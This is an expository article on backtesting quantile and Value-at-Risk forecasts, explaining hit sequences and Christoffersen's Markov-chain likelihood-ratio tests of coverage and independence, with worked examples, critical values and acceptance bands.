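# Testing whether the misses of quantile forecasts are independent over time: likelihood-ratio and running-window tests

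## Quantile forecasts, hits and the null hypothesis

A quantile forecast is a threshold that a future outcome will fall below with a stated probability. If a weather service gives tomorrow's minimum temperature a 5% chance of falling below −4 °C, then −4 °C is its 5% quantile forecast. Banks issue quantile forecasts every trading day, called Value-at-Risk (VaR). If a bank reports a one-day 1% VaR of $10 million, it expects to lose more than $10 million on one day in a hundred. An interval forecast, which gives a range for the outcome, has a quantile at each end.

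Most methods for checking such forecasts come from banking. Since 1998, regulators have required banks with large trading operations to hold capital in proportion to their VaR, which the banks compute with their own models (Campbell, 2005, *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*). Somebody therefore has to compare the forecasts with what happened, a procedure called backtesting.

### From outcomes to hits

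The comparison is simple. For each day the checker writes 1 if the outcome fell beyond the threshold and 0 if it did not. A 1 is a hit (many sources say exception, exceedance or violation), and the probability of a hit that the forecaster states is the coverage rate, p. With y_t for the outcome on day t and q_t for the threshold:

I_t = 1 if y_t < q_t, and I_t = 0 otherwise.

Here are ten invented days of returns on a portfolio, in percent, with a 5% quantile forecast for each.

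| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | −1.6 | −1.6 | −1.7 | −1.7 | −1.7 | −1.8 | −1.9 | −1.9 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Return | 0.4 | −0.9 | 1.1 | −1.8 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −6.3 | 0.8 | −1.7 | 0.3 |
| Hit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row is the hit sequence, which records whether each return passed the threshold but not by how much. The return passed it by a tenth of a point on day 4 and by 4.4 points on day 7, yet both days count as 1. Day 9 came within a tenth of a point and counts as 0. Christoffersen and Pelletier (2003), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, accept this loss of information because a VaR forecast specifies only how often hits will occur, not how large they will be. They regard this limitation as a major drawback of VaR itself.

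Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, proposed a score that also reflects the size of the misses. Each hit gets one point plus the square of the distance by which the return passed the threshold, so day 4 would score 1.01 and day 7 would score 20.36. A good forecaster should expect 2.5 hits in 250 days at a coverage rate of 1%, but the total to expect under Lopez's score is harder to determine because it depends on the distribution of the returns, which nobody knows.

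### Coverage on average and coverage on every day

A forecaster has correct unconditional coverage if hits occur at rate p on average. Conditional coverage is a stronger property: the probability of a hit is p on every single day, given everything known when the forecast was made. If F_{t−1} stands for that information, the requirement reads

P(I_t = 1 | F_{t−1}) = p for every t.

Averaging this over all days gives unconditional coverage, but the reverse does not follow, as an example with changing volatility shows. Suppose returns are normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 in calm months and 2 in turbulent ones, with equally many of each. A forecaster who ignores the difference and gives −2.6 as the 5% quantile every day will see hits on about 5% of days. But the probability of a hit is roughly 0.5% on a calm day and 9.7% on a turbulent one, so the stated 5% is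 wrong every day. Lopez made the general point that forecasts that ignore changes in variance can have the right coverage on average but the wrong coverage at any given time.

Because the turbulent months come in blocks, this forecaster's hits also bunch together. A count of hits will not reveal it. Take two records of 1,000 days, each with 50 hits against a 5% quantile. In record A the hits are scattered, and only twice does one hit directly follow another. In record B they come in ten runs of five consecutive days. (Neither record begins or ends with a hit.)

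| | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits in 1,000 days | 50 (5.0%) | 50 (5.0%) |
| Hits on the day after a hit | 2 of 50 (4%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Hits on the day after a day without one | 48 of 949 (5.1%) | 10 of 949 (1.1%) |

A test that uses only the total number of hits gives the same result for both records, and it rejects neither, since the rate is exactly 5%. But after a hit in the second forecaster's record, the chance of another the next day is 80%. If 50 hits fall at random among 1,000 days, we should expect about two or three pairs on consecutive days. Evenly spaced hits, one every twentieth day, would be as predictable as runs of five.

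Real forecasts behave like this too. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, examined 3,617 one-day forecasts for futures on the S&P 500 share index, from 2008 to the start of 2022. One of their methods, historical simulation, sets the next day's threshold at the quantile of recent outcomes, here the last 250. Its 5% forecasts had a hit rate of 5.2%. A test of the hit count gave a p-value of 0.70, meaning that correct forecasts would produce a hit rate at least this far from 5% about 70% of the time. When the test also accounted for whether the previous day was a hit, the p-value fell to 0.006.

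Christoffersen and Pelletier note that large losses in rapid succession are more likely to bankrupt a bank, and Campbell suggests that four losses in a row beyond the 1% VaR may be a worse sign than eight spread evenly over time. The regulators' rule, however, counts hits over the last 250 trading days and raises the capital requirement only from the fifth hit onwards, so the four in a row would not raise it.

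That rule belongs to the first stage of the subject. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, tested whether the number of hits fits the stated rate. Three years later Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, objected that most of the literature assumed forecast errors of constant variance, even where this was clearly false, and went on to check average coverage alone. He added the requirement that hits be independent over time. Diebold (2018), in *Peter Christoffersen and Forecast Evaluation*, recalls that the work formed part of Christoffersen's doctoral dissertation, and connects it to a rule for forecasts of every kind: "Errors from optimal forecasts can't be forecastable." (Diebold uses "hit" for an outcome inside the interval, so his zeros and ones are the reverse of those used here.)

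### Deriving the null hypothesis

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement precise enough for data to contradict. We can derive one from conditional coverage in three steps.

First, write the probability of a whole sequence of hits and non-hits, i_1 to i_T, as a chain of one-day probabilities:

P(I_1 = i_1, …, I_T = i_T) = P(I_1 = i_1) × P(I_2 = i_2 | I_1 = i_1) × … × P(I_T = i_T | I_1 = i_1, …, I_{T−1} = i_{T−1}).

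This holds for any random variables whatever.

Second, each factor is a probability conditional on the earlier hits, which are part of F_{t−1} because all the earlier thresholds and outcomes are known by the end of day t−1. Under conditional coverage, the probability of a hit is p whatever F_{t−1} contains, so averaging over all the situations that share the same history of hits also gives p. Each factor therefore equals p if there was a hit that day and 1 − p if there was not.

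Third, multiply. For a sequence with n hits in T days,

P(I_1 = i_1, …, I_T = i_T) = p^n × (1 − p)^{T−n}.

The joint probability is now a product of one factor per day, and no factor depends on any other day, so the hits are independent. Each I_t is a Bernoulli variable, which equals 1 with a fixed probability p and 0 otherwise, and p is the same every day. The hits are therefore i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) Bernoulli(p). Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier (2007), in *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data*, start from the same one-day condition and credit Christoffersen's 1998 paper with showing that it implies i.i.d. Bernoulli(p) hits.

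The derivation does not assume a particular distribution for the outcomes. Returns may have fat tails, and their volatility may double overnight, but a correct forecaster adjusts the threshold to match. In the example with calm and turbulent months, the correct thresholds are −1.64 and −3.29, which make the probability of a hit 5% in both kinds of month. The derivation does require a threshold with probability exactly p below it, which always exists when outcomes vary continuously. It also requires forecasts one step ahead, because even a perfect forecaster's hits can depend on one another when forecasts reach several days ahead and overlap.

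The null therefore has no unknown parameter. The forecaster has announced p, and nothing else appears in the formula, so the test requires no volatility estimate or model of returns. Christoffersen and Pelletier use this to simulate as many hit sequences as they like under the null and show how a test statistic behaves when the forecasts are correct. A null of independence at an unspecified rate would be less convenient, because the rate would have to be estimated from the data.

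### Why independent hits do not prove a forecast correct

Correct forecasts produce i.i.d. Bernoulli(p) hits, but forecasts that ignore useful information can produce them too. Consider a variant of the volatility example in which a fresh coin toss decides each morning whether the day will be calm or turbulent, and everybody can see the coin. A forecaster who never looks at it can still pick a constant threshold, close to −2.6, that yields hits on exactly 5% of days. Those hits are independent because the tosses are. Anyone who has seen the coin knows that the probability of a hit is about 0.5% on a calm day and nearly 10% on a turbulent one. No test of the hit sequence alone can detect this fault, because the sequence has exactly the distribution it would have under the null hypothesis.

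*On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues, 2018) treats i.i.d. hits at the right rate as a necessary condition for a forecast to be optimal relative to a given set of information. Two forecasters can therefore both be doing as well as possible with the information they have, even if one has better information. Campbell goes further and calls the right rate and independence together a "complete characterization" of an accurate VaR, and *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) credits Christoffersen with the result that forecasts are valid "if and only if" both hold. These stronger claims are true only for someone who has no information besides the past hits.

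The full requirement, as Berkowitz and colleagues state it, is that the difference I_t − p must be uncorrelated with every function of what was known beforehand, including past returns and the VaR forecasts themselves. Checking this requires more data than the record of zeros and ones.

Tests differ in which parts of the hit sequence they use. Kupiec's test does not use the order of the hits, Christoffersen's goes back one day, and a later test by Engle and Manganelli goes back four. In the study by Dimitriadis and Puke, the 1% forecasts from historical simulation passed the first two tests, with p-values of 0.137 and 0.149, and failed the third, with a p-value of 0.002, even though it too used only information in the hit sequence. Passing a test for dependence from one day to the next therefore does not show that the hits are i.i.d.

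### The statistical terms

Under the null, records A and B have exactly the same probability, 0.05^50 × 0.95^950, because the formula uses only the number of hits. Every particular sequence of 1,000 days is improbable, so record B's low probability alone is not evidence against the forecaster. Record B is evidence against the null because it is enormously more probable under another hypothesis, in which hits tend to follow hits. That hypothesis raises the probability of record A very little.

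The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the observed data. A likelihood ratio divides the likelihood of one hypothesis by that of another. In the ten-day example, which has two hits, the likelihood at the stated rate of 5% is 0.05² × 0.95⁸, or about 0.0017. The best-fitting rate is two in ten, or 20%, which gives a likelihood of 0.2² × 0.8⁸, or about 0.0067. The second likelihood is roughly 4 times the first. Statisticians usually take twice the natural logarithm of this ratio, here 2.80, and call the result the likelihood-ratio statistic. The statistic is zero when the null fits as well as the best alternative and grows as the null fits worse.

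To judge whether 2.80 is large, the tester computes the p-value, the probability that a correct forecaster would score at least that much. With ten days and a 5% hit rate, this happens whenever there are two or more hits, which has a probability of 8.6%. The tester chooses a significance level beforehand, often 5%, and rejects the null if the p-value is at or below it. Since 8.6% is above 5%, the tester does not reject the null here.

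When the null is true and the record is long, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution, which can be used to approximate the p-value. This is the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard normal variables. The number of squares in the sum, called the degrees of freedom, equals the number of restrictions that the null imposes on the alternative. Here the null imposes one restriction (the rate is 5%), and the chi-square distribution gives a p-value of about 9.5% instead of the exact 8.6%. The approximation is close here even with only ten days, but it may not be when hits are rare.

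The size of a test is the probability that it rejects a true null. Ideally it equals the significance level, but a poor approximation can make it much higher or lower. Power is the probability that the test rejects a false null, and in this field it is often low. Campbell reports Kupiec's calculation for a bank that reports its 3% quantile as its 1% quantile. The count test detects this only about 65% of the time with one year of daily data, and roughly 90% of the time with two. Dependence can be even harder to detect. Lopez simulated returns with changing volatility and applied tests of 5% size to faulty 1% forecasts from historical simulation. The count test rejected the forecasts in 23% of the runs, and the joint test of rate and independence rejected them in 33%.

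## Likelihood-ratio tests against a first-order Markov chain

In record B, where the 50 hits came in ten runs of five, there was a hit on 80% of the days after a hit and on about 1% of the other days. Christoffersen's test of independence compares these two frequencies. It requires an alternative hypothesis under which they can differ, and Christoffersen chose the simplest one, a first-order Markov chain. This is a random sequence in which the probability of the next value depends only on the present value.

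### The Markov alternative

For a sequence of hits, the chain has two parameters: π01, the probability of a hit after a day without one, and π11, the probability of a hit after a day with one.

| | No hit today | Hit today |
|---|---|---|
| No hit yesterday | 1 − π01 | π01 |
| Hit yesterday | 1 − π11 | π11 |

The first subscript stands for yesterday and the second for today. *2T-POT Hawkes model for left- and right-tail conditional quantile forecasts* (2022) reverses this order, so its π10 is the π01 used here.

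If π01 = π11, the probability of a hit today does not depend on whether there was one yesterday, and the chain reduces to independent hits at a constant rate. If π01 = π11 = p, that rate is also the one the forecaster promised, and the hit sequence is i.i.d. Bernoulli(p), as correct forecasts produce. Both hypotheses are therefore special cases of the chain, as a likelihood-ratio test requires.

The difference π11 − π01 measures the strength of the dependence and, once the chain has settled at its long-run hit rate, equals the correlation between hits on consecutive days. Berkowitz and colleagues describe Christoffersen's test as one that uses a single consequence of correct forecasts, that this correlation is zero.

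### From four counts to three statistics

As an example, a new record of 1,001 days has 50 hits against a 5% quantile forecast. It begins and ends with a day without a hit, and 8 of the hits come directly after another hit. The 1,001 days give 1,000 transitions from one day to the next, of four possible kinds. T_ij is the number of times j followed i, so T01 counts the hits that came after a day without one.

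| | No hit today | Hit today | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hit yesterday | T00 = 908 | T01 = 42 | 950 |
| Hit yesterday | T10 = 42 | T11 = 8 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

These four counts are all that the tests use. Under the Markov alternative, a day that follows a non-hit contributes a factor π01 to the likelihood if it has a hit and 1 − π01 if it does not. A day that follows a hit contributes π11 or 1 − π11. Multiplying the factors gives

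L(π01, π11) = (1 − π01)^T00 × π01^T01 × (1 − π11)^T10 × π11^T11.

The first day has no predecessor in the record, so it contributes no factor. Statisticians describe this as conditioning on the first observation.

The product splits into a part that contains only π01 and a part that contains only π11. Each part has the form of a likelihood for independent draws at a constant rate, and the rate that maximizes such a likelihood is the observed frequency. The estimates are therefore

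π̂01 = T01 / (T00 + T01) = 42/950 = 4.4%,

π̂11 = T11 / (T10 + T11) = 8/50 = 16%.

If the hits are independent, one rate π applies after hits and non-hits alike, and the likelihood simplifies to

L(π) = (1 − π)^(T00 + T10) × π^(T01 + T11).

The best-fitting value of π is the overall hit rate, π̂ = (T01 + T11)/1,000 = 5%. Under the hypothesis of correct forecasts, π equals the stated rate p, so there is nothing to estimate and the likelihood is L(p).

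Each of the three statistics is twice the difference between two log-likelihoods:

LRuc = 2 [ln L(π̂) − ln L(p)]

LRind = 2 [ln L(π̂01, π̂11) − ln L(π̂)]

LRcc = 2 [ln L(π̂01, π̂11) − ln L(p)]

LRuc, Kupiec's test of the hit count, has one degree of freedom. LRind also has one, because its null hypothesis reduces two free probabilities to one. LRcc has two, because its null hypothesis fixes both probabilities.

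In the example, the log-likelihood is −194.03 for the fitted Markov chain and −198.52 for independent hits at 5%, so the record is about 89 times as probable under the chain as under independence. Because the estimated hit rate equals the stated 5%, L(π̂) and L(p) are equal, which gives LRuc = 0 and LRind = LRcc = 8.97. The chi-square approximation gives a p-value of about 0.003 for LRind and 0.011 for LRcc.

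LRind, which is 8.97 here, also equals twice the sum, over the four cells, of the observed count times the logarithm of observed over expected. If hits were independent, we would expect 5% of the 50 days after a hit, or 2.5 days, to have a hit too. The other three expected counts follow from the totals.

| Transition | Observed | Expected | Observed × ln(observed/expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hit, then no hit | 908 | 902.5 | 5.517 |
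| No hit, then hit | 42 | 47.5 | −5.169 |
| Hit, then no hit | 42 | 47.5 | −5.169 |
| Hit, then hit | 8 | 2.5 | 9.305 |

Every cell differs from its expected count by 5.5, but that difference matters far more when the expected count is 2.5 than when it is 902.5. The evidence for clustering in 1,001 days of forecasts therefore rests on a few pairs of adjacent hits. For the earlier records A and B, the same calculation gives an LRind of 0.12 for A, whose hits are scattered, and 236 for B, whose hits come in runs of five.

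Pearson's older chi-squared test also uses a table of observed and expected counts. It adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected count. *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts* (2001) recasts Christoffersen's tests in this form. The two versions agree in very long records. Here Pearson's statistic is 13.4 and the likelihood-ratio statistic is 8.97, which suggests that the chi-square approximation may be inaccurate with an expected count of 2.5.

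The likelihood of these 1,000 transitions under independence is about 10^−86, and a record four times as long would have a likelihood too small for a computer to store in the usual format. In *Backtesting And Stresstesting*, lecture slides on risk forecasting, Danielsson (2025) recommends adding the logarithms of the probabilities rather than taking the logarithm of their product.

### Why the joint statistic is a sum

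Adding LRuc and LRind gives

2 [ln L(π̂) − ln L(p)] + 2 [ln L(π̂01, π̂11) − ln L(π̂)].

When LRuc and LRind are added, the term ln L(π̂) appears once with each sign and cancels, leaving LRcc. The identity LRcc = LRuc + LRind is therefore exact in a sample of any length.

LRuc and LRind add up to the joint statistic only if both use the same value of ln L(π̂). LRind uses the first day only as the starting point of the first transition, so LRuc must leave that day out of its count too. If software computes LRuc from all the days and LRind from the transitions, the two will not quite add up to the joint statistic.

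The ten-day example shows how large the discrepancy can be in a short record. Its hits fell on days 4 and 7, so its nine transitions are T00 = 5, T01 = 2, T10 = 2 and T11 = 0. LRuc is 2.80 when computed from all ten days and 3.17 when computed from the nine transitions, because two hits in nine days are further from 5% than two in ten. LRind is 1.16, so LRcc is 3.17 + 1.16 = 4.33. The discrepancy is usually negligible over 1,000 days.

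Nielsen (2017), in *Tales From the Unit Interval*, recommends using the identity to interpret a rejection. When LRcc is large, its two components show whether the cause is the hit rate, dependence or both. In Danielsson's results for the S&P 500 from 1998 to 2009, forecasts from GARCH, a model in which tomorrow's variance depends on today's variance and the latest squared return, had an LRuc of 16.9 and an LRind of 0.00. For historical simulation, the values were 24.9 and 4.11. Both sets of forecasts fail the joint test decisively, but the GARCH forecasts fail only because of their hit rate, while historical simulation also shows dependence from one day to the next (p = 0.04).

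The test results depend heavily on the sample period. When Danielsson ended the sample in 2006, before the financial crisis, historical simulation had an LRuc of 0.05 and an LRind of 1.52 and passed both tests.

### Independence at some rate and independence at the stated rate

LRind and LRcc are easy to confuse because they have the same alternative and both of their nulls set π01 equal to π11. LRind estimates this common rate from the record without using p, whereas LRcc fixes it at the p that the forecaster announced.

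Suppose a forecaster's 5% quantile is really an 8% quantile, but the hits are independent. Then the null of LRind is true, but the null of LRcc is false because the hit rate is not 5%. The table compares such a record with the clustered one and with a third that has slightly too many hits and adjacent pairs of hits. Each record has 1,000 transitions and a stated rate of 5%, and begins and ends without a hit. P-values from the chi-square approximation are in parentheses.

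| Record | Hits | Hits after a hit (expected) | LRuc | LRind | LRcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered, right rate | 50 | 8 (2.5) | 0 (1.00) | 8.97 (0.003) | 8.97 (0.011) |
| Scattered, wrong rate | 80 | 6 (6.4) | 16.16 (<0.001) | 0.03 (0.86) | 16.19 (<0.001) |
| Slightly off on both | 63 | 8 (4.0) | 3.30 (0.069) | 3.73 (0.053) | 7.03 (0.030) |

A rejection by LRcc is therefore not evidence of clustering. LRcc is nearly twice as large in the scattered record as in the clustered one, although adjacent pairs occur in the scattered record almost exactly as often as expected by chance. *2T-POT Hawkes model for left- and right-tail conditional quantile forecasts* explains that the joint test rejects if the forecasts made after a hit, or those made after a day without one, are significantly biased overall, so a forecaster who is equally biased after both will fail it.

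Danielsson's slides add to the confusion by using the letter ρ for both the stated VaR probability and the common rate under independence. A reader who assumes both are 5% will compute LRcc but call it LRind. For the scattered record, this gives 16.19 instead of 0.03, so the reader will wrongly report strong clustering.

The null of LRind also assumes a single hit rate for the whole record, so pooling series with different rates can make independent hits look dependent. Suppose two series of equal length have independent hits, one at a rate of 2% and the other at 8%. A hit in the pooled data probably comes from the 8% series, and so does the day after it. In the pooled counts, hits therefore follow hits 6.8% of the time and follow non-hits 4.9% of the time. This adds only about 0.3 to LRind with 1,000 transitions, but the effect grows in proportion to the number of transitions and exceeds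 300 with a million.

Xi, Moallemi and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Volatility in Prediction Markets*, where they made about 6.8 million hourly forecasts of price ranges for contracts on Kalshi, an exchange where people trade on the outcomes of events such as elections and sports matches. LRind on the pooled hits was in the thousands, far above the 5% critical value of 3.84. Differences in hit rate between contracts create spurious dependence in pooled data, so the large statistic is little evidence that hits on any one contract cluster. Computing LRind separately for each contract avoids the problem if each has enough hits.

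### Why the joint test gives the weaker verdict

On the clustered record, LRind and LRcc both equal 8.97, but at the 1% significance level the LRind test rejects the forecasts and the LRcc test does not. The results differ because the tester compares LRind to a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.3%, and LRcc to one with two degrees of freedom, which gives about 1.1%.

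The second degree of freedom allows for chance variation in the hit rate. A correct forecaster's hit rate is rarely exactly 5%, and the small deviations add about 1 to LRcc on average. In the clustered record the rate happened to be exactly 5% and added nothing, but the reference distribution includes the same allowance. The strong evidence of dependence therefore counts for less in the joint test than in a test of independence alone.

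Campbell measured this loss in a simulation. The probability of a hit against the 5% VaR was 20% after a hit and 4.2% otherwise, or 5% overall. With one year of daily data, the independence test detected this dependence 56% of the time and the joint test 50%. Campbell concludes that a separate test is better when there is reason to expect one particular fault.

The joint test has the advantage when the hit rate is slightly wrong and the misses are slightly dependent. In the third record of the table, neither the hit rate nor the dependence is significant at the 5% level when tested separately (p = 0.069 and 0.053), but the joint test is (p = 0.030). Running the two separate tests at the 5% level and rejecting if either one rejects is not equivalent to the joint test. In long records, this rule would reject correct forecasts almost 10% of the time, because the two statistics are nearly independent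 under the null.

Forecasts that react too slowly to changing volatility usually have both faults, at least in samples of a year or so. In Lopez's simulations, LRcc rejected all seven faulty methods of forecasting the 1% VaR, including historical simulation, more often than LRuc did, by 2 to 10 percentage points. Its power was still low when the fault was subtle. Two of the methods estimated volatility by a weighted average of past squared returns, which stayed close to the true volatility. LRcc rejected these in only 7% and 12% of the runs, compared with the 5% expected for correct forecasts.

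### When no hit follows a hit

Adjacent hits are rare when p is small. A correct 1% forecast produces an adjacent pair on one day in 10,000, so about nine out of ten records of 1,000 days will contain none. T11 and π̂11 are then both zero, and many programs return an error when they evaluate T11 × ln π̂11 because ln 0 is undefined.

The test itself is still perfectly usable. A hit that never follows a hit contributes no factor to the likelihood, and every non-hit after a hit contributes 1 − 0 = 1. The part of the formula that contains π11 is therefore equal to 1, and Christoffersen and Pelletier simply drop it:

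L(π̂01, 0) = (1 − π̂01)^T00 × π̂01^T01.

The three statistics then follow as before. The calculation for the ten-day example used this rule.

If a record has no hits, or its only hit is on the last day, then no day follows a hit and the record contains no information about π11. Nielsen counts such cases as non-rejections because they show neither dependence nor an excess of hits. They are not unusual in short records, since a correct 1% forecast goes 250 days without a hit about 8% of the time.

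Even when LRind can be computed, it provides little information if no hit immediately follows another. With ten hits in 1,000 transitions and a 1% forecast, LRind is 0.20 if no hits are adjacent, 2.97 if there is one adjacent pair, and 8.97 if there are two. The test therefore rejects at the 5% level with two pairs but not with one, so the result can depend on where a single hit falls. Because the smooth chi-square distribution poorly approximates a statistic that jumps this much, Christoffersen and Pelletier rely on simulated p-values.

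In *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns*, Alswaidan, Jin and Varner (2026) tested their forecasts for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 on 572 days of held-out data, from January 2024 to April 2026. The forecasts passed the joint test, LRcc. To assess how informative a pass is in a record of this length, they simulated hits that clustered according to a Markov chain and recorded how often LRcc detected the clustering. The test had high power at a coverage rate of 5%, which gives about 29 hits, but at 1%, which gives about six, it detected only severe clustering. The simulation favoured the test, since the hits followed exactly the kind of dependence for which Christoffersen designed it.

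### Hits that avoid each other

LRind measures how far apart π̂01 and π̂11 are, regardless of which is larger, so a record with too few adjacent hits can also fail the test. If 50 hits in 1,000 transitions fall on every twentieth day, no hit directly follows another, whereas independent hits would produce 2.5 such pairs on average. Then π̂11 is 0, π̂01 is 5.3%, and LRind is 5.27, with a p-value of 0.022.

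A rejection therefore indicates clustering only when π̂11 − π̂01 is positive. The difference is +11.6 percentage points in the clustered record and −5.3 in the evenly spaced one. A positive difference suggests that the forecaster adjusts the threshold too little after a large loss. A negative one could arise if the forecaster moves the threshold so far after each hit that another hit the next day is almost impossible.

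A one-sided test for clustering uses the square root of LRind, with the sign of π̂11 − π̂01. Under the null this statistic is approximately standard normal, and large positive values indicate clustering. For the clustered record it is 2.99, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.0014.

The test is much less able to detect avoidance than clustering, because the number of adjacent pairs of hits can't fall below zero. With 50 hits, the expected number of pairs is 2.5, and the actual number can rise to 49 but can fall by only 2.5. With ten hits against a 1% forecast, the most extreme avoidance gives the LRind of 0.20 already mentioned, so avoidance can never lead the test to reject independence.

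### Dependence beyond one day

In a first-order chain, the correlation between hits k days apart is (π11 − π01)^k, which shrinks quickly unless π11 − π01 is close to 1. In the chain fitted to the clustered record, the probability of a hit is 16% on the day after a hit, 6.3% two days after and 5.1% three days after, which is close to the average. Correct forecasts require zero correlation between hits at every distance, as Berkowitz and colleagues point out, but the test examines only hits one day apart.

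The first-order Markov test cannot detect some kinds of dependence. Campbell gives the example of a hit whose probability depends on whether there was a hit one week earlier, but not on what happened the day before. Another example is a record with 50 hits in 1,000 transitions, in which 20 hits come exactly two days after another, with no hit in between, and three come the day after another. The estimated chance of a hit two days after a hit is about 40%, but LRind is only 0.10 because the three adjacent pairs are close to the 2.5 expected by chance.

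Danielsson gives the example of hits on days 1, 3, 5 and 7, which the test does not detect as a cluster. In a long record made up of many such runs, LRind may well reject independence, because hits on consecutive days would be conspicuously absent. But π̂11 would then be smaller than π̂01, so the tester would conclude that hits tend to be spread apart, when in fact they come in bursts.

When hits are rare, the tests can miss even an extreme burst. Suppose that a 1% forecast has ten hits in a 1,000-day record, all within 37 days, one every fourth day. A bank would regard those weeks as a disaster. But because the hit count is exactly right and no two hits are adjacent, LRind and LRcc are both 0.20, the same as if the hits had come 100 days apart.

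Changing volatility usually creates some dependence between hits on adjacent days, but it may be weak. The forecaster who gave −2.6 as the 5% quantile in both calm and turbulent months had nearly all the hits in turbulent months. The probability of a hit is therefore about 9% on the day after a hit and just under 5% after other days. Over 1,000 days, this gives around five pairs of hits on adjacent days, compared with between two and three if hits were independent. A record with 50 hits and five such pairs has an LRind of 2.21 and a p-value of 0.14, so the forecaster would pass the test.

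In this example the probability of a hit stays at about 9% throughout the turbulent month. Most of the evidence therefore lies in pairs of hits several days apart, which LRind does not use. Nielsen simulated returns with changing volatility and made the forecasts by historical simulation. In records of 1,000 days, Nielsen found that tests that used the previous ten days rejected roughly twice as often as tests that used only the previous day.

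Forecasts for periods shorter than a day raise a related difficulty because volatility tends to follow a regular pattern within the trading day. If a forecaster ignores a daily burst of volatility when the market opens, hits will recur at the same time each morning, many periods apart. In *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, Clements and Taylor (2003) studied intraday returns on FTSE 100 futures and concluded that Christoffersen's test is inappropriate when volatility has such a cycle. They instead use a regression-based test and a modified Markov test.

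## Critical values and acceptance bands at different significance levels

A tester rejects the null when a likelihood-ratio statistic exceeds a critical value. If the chi-square approximation holds, the critical value depends only on the significance level and the degrees of freedom.

| Significance level | One degree of freedom (LRuc, LRind) | Two degrees of freedom (LRcc) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.71 | 4.61 |
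| 5% | 3.84 | 5.99 |
| 1% | 6.63 | 9.21 |

The critical values in the first column are the squares of 1.645, 1.960 and 2.576, the two-sided limits for a standard normal variable. Those in the second column equal −2 ln α, where α is the significance level. Since the statistic is twice the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the joint test rejects at the 5% level when the record is more than 20 times as probable under the fitted Markov chain as under the null, and at the 1% level when it is more than 100 times as probable. For tests with one degree of freedom, the corresponding ratios are 6.8 and 27.6.

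### Bands for the number of hits

For a given T and p, LRuc depends only on the number of hits. We can therefore compute it for 0, 1, 2 hits and so on, and list the counts for which it stays below the cut-off. With 250 days and a 1% forecast, the values are:

| Hits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRuc | 5.03 | 1.18 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 1.96 | 3.56 | 5.50 | 7.73 |

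At the 5% level the acceptance band runs from one hit to six. The same calculation gives the other bands.

| Days | p | Expected hits | 10% level | 5% level | 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1% | 2.5 | 1–5 | 1–6 | 0–7 |
| 250 | 5% | 12.5 | 8–18 | 7–19 | 5–22 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 6–15 | 5–16 | 4–19 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 40–61 | 38–64 | 34–68 |

One year of data is a weak test of a 1% forecast. At the 5% significance level, the acceptance band includes observed hit rates from 0.4% to 2.4%, so a forecaster with more than twice the expected number of hits can still pass. These bands apply to a single fixed sample, and a tester who recomputes the count every day over overlapping windows needs wider ones.

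### Bands for adjacent hits

If the record begins and ends without a hit, LRind depends on two numbers, the number of hits and the number of adjacent pairs of hits. The next table holds the number of hits near its expected value and shows how many adjacent pairs LRind accepts. The last column gives the true probability of falling outside the 5% band if the hits are independent. This is the share of all possible arrangements of that many hits among the days, all equally likely, that fall outside the band.

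| Days | Hits | 10% level | 5% level | 1% level | True chance of leaving the 5% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0–1 | 2.4% |
| 250 | 12 | 0–2 | 0–2 | 0–3 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 0–7 | 10.7% |

Every entry in the last column should be 5%, but none is close. With 50 hits, most of the false alarms come from records in which no two hits are adjacent, which make up 7.6% of all placements. The test rejects these records because they have too few adjacent hits, rather than because their hits cluster.

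### What the choice of level trades

A lower significance level means fewer false alarms and more missed clustering. Suppose a forecaster has 50 hits in 1,000 days, and the hits cluster as strongly as in the chain fitted to the clustered record in the previous section, where the probability of a hit was 16% after a hit and 4.4% otherwise. The number of adjacent pairs then exceeds five, the upper limit at the 5% level, about 84% of the time. It exceeds seven, the upper limit at the 1% level, about 55% of the time. Moving from the 5% level to the 1% level therefore raises the chance of missing the clustering from about 16% to about 45%, and lowers the chance that independent hits produce too many pairs from 3.1% to 0.2%.

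Which level is better depends partly on the consequences of a rejection. A bank that investigates its model after each rejection can tolerate more false alarms than a regulator who imposes a penalty. With a year of data, these tests have so little power that a strict level leaves hardly any chance of detecting a fault. That is a good reason to use 10%, as Berkowitz and colleagues do in their comparison of tests. Even at that level, the joint Markov test detected faulty 1% forecasts from historical simulation in only 7% to 23% of simulated 250-day records, depending on which of four trading desks the simulated returns were modelled on.

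### Why the chi-square approximation fails when hits are rare

The chi-square distribution is continuous, but with few hits the statistics can take only a few values. Three hits in 250 days give an LRind of 0.07 if no two are adjacent and 5.43 if two are. The 5% cut-off is 3.84, so one adjacent pair is enough to reject independence. The same is true with four hits, where one adjacent pair gives 4.11, but not with five, where it gives 3.15. The nominal 5% test of independence rejects only about 1.4% of the 250-day records that a correct 1% forecaster might produce.

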